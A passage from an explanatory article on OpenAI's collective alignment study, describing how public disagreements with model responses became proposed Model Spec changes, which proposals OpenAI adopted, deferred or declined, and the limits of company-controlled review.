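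The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed rule changes in two ways. In the first, a language model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. Only the second method revealed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researchers did not ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

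OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and declined some. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one adopted change clarified the rule on persuasive political content. The rule now allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because it risked targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that change until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and adds that the company, not the public, makes the final decision.

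Such a review makes sense because participants judged single responses and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people could order personalised propaganda, or whether a chatbot can tell adults from children. The review also shows that a preference can be real and widely shared and still be a poor basis for a rule. But the review lets the company discard any result it dislikes, and the public has to trust the company's reasons.

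The study is less informative about disagreements between cultures because it focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that, because of cultural divides, any single default may leave some people dissatisfied, and suggests that future work could produce several defaults for different value systems.

OpenAI released the participants' criteria as CoVal in January 2026. In March it gave a fuller account of how it revises the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The account lists public surveys among the company's sources of feedback but does not report any new surveys.
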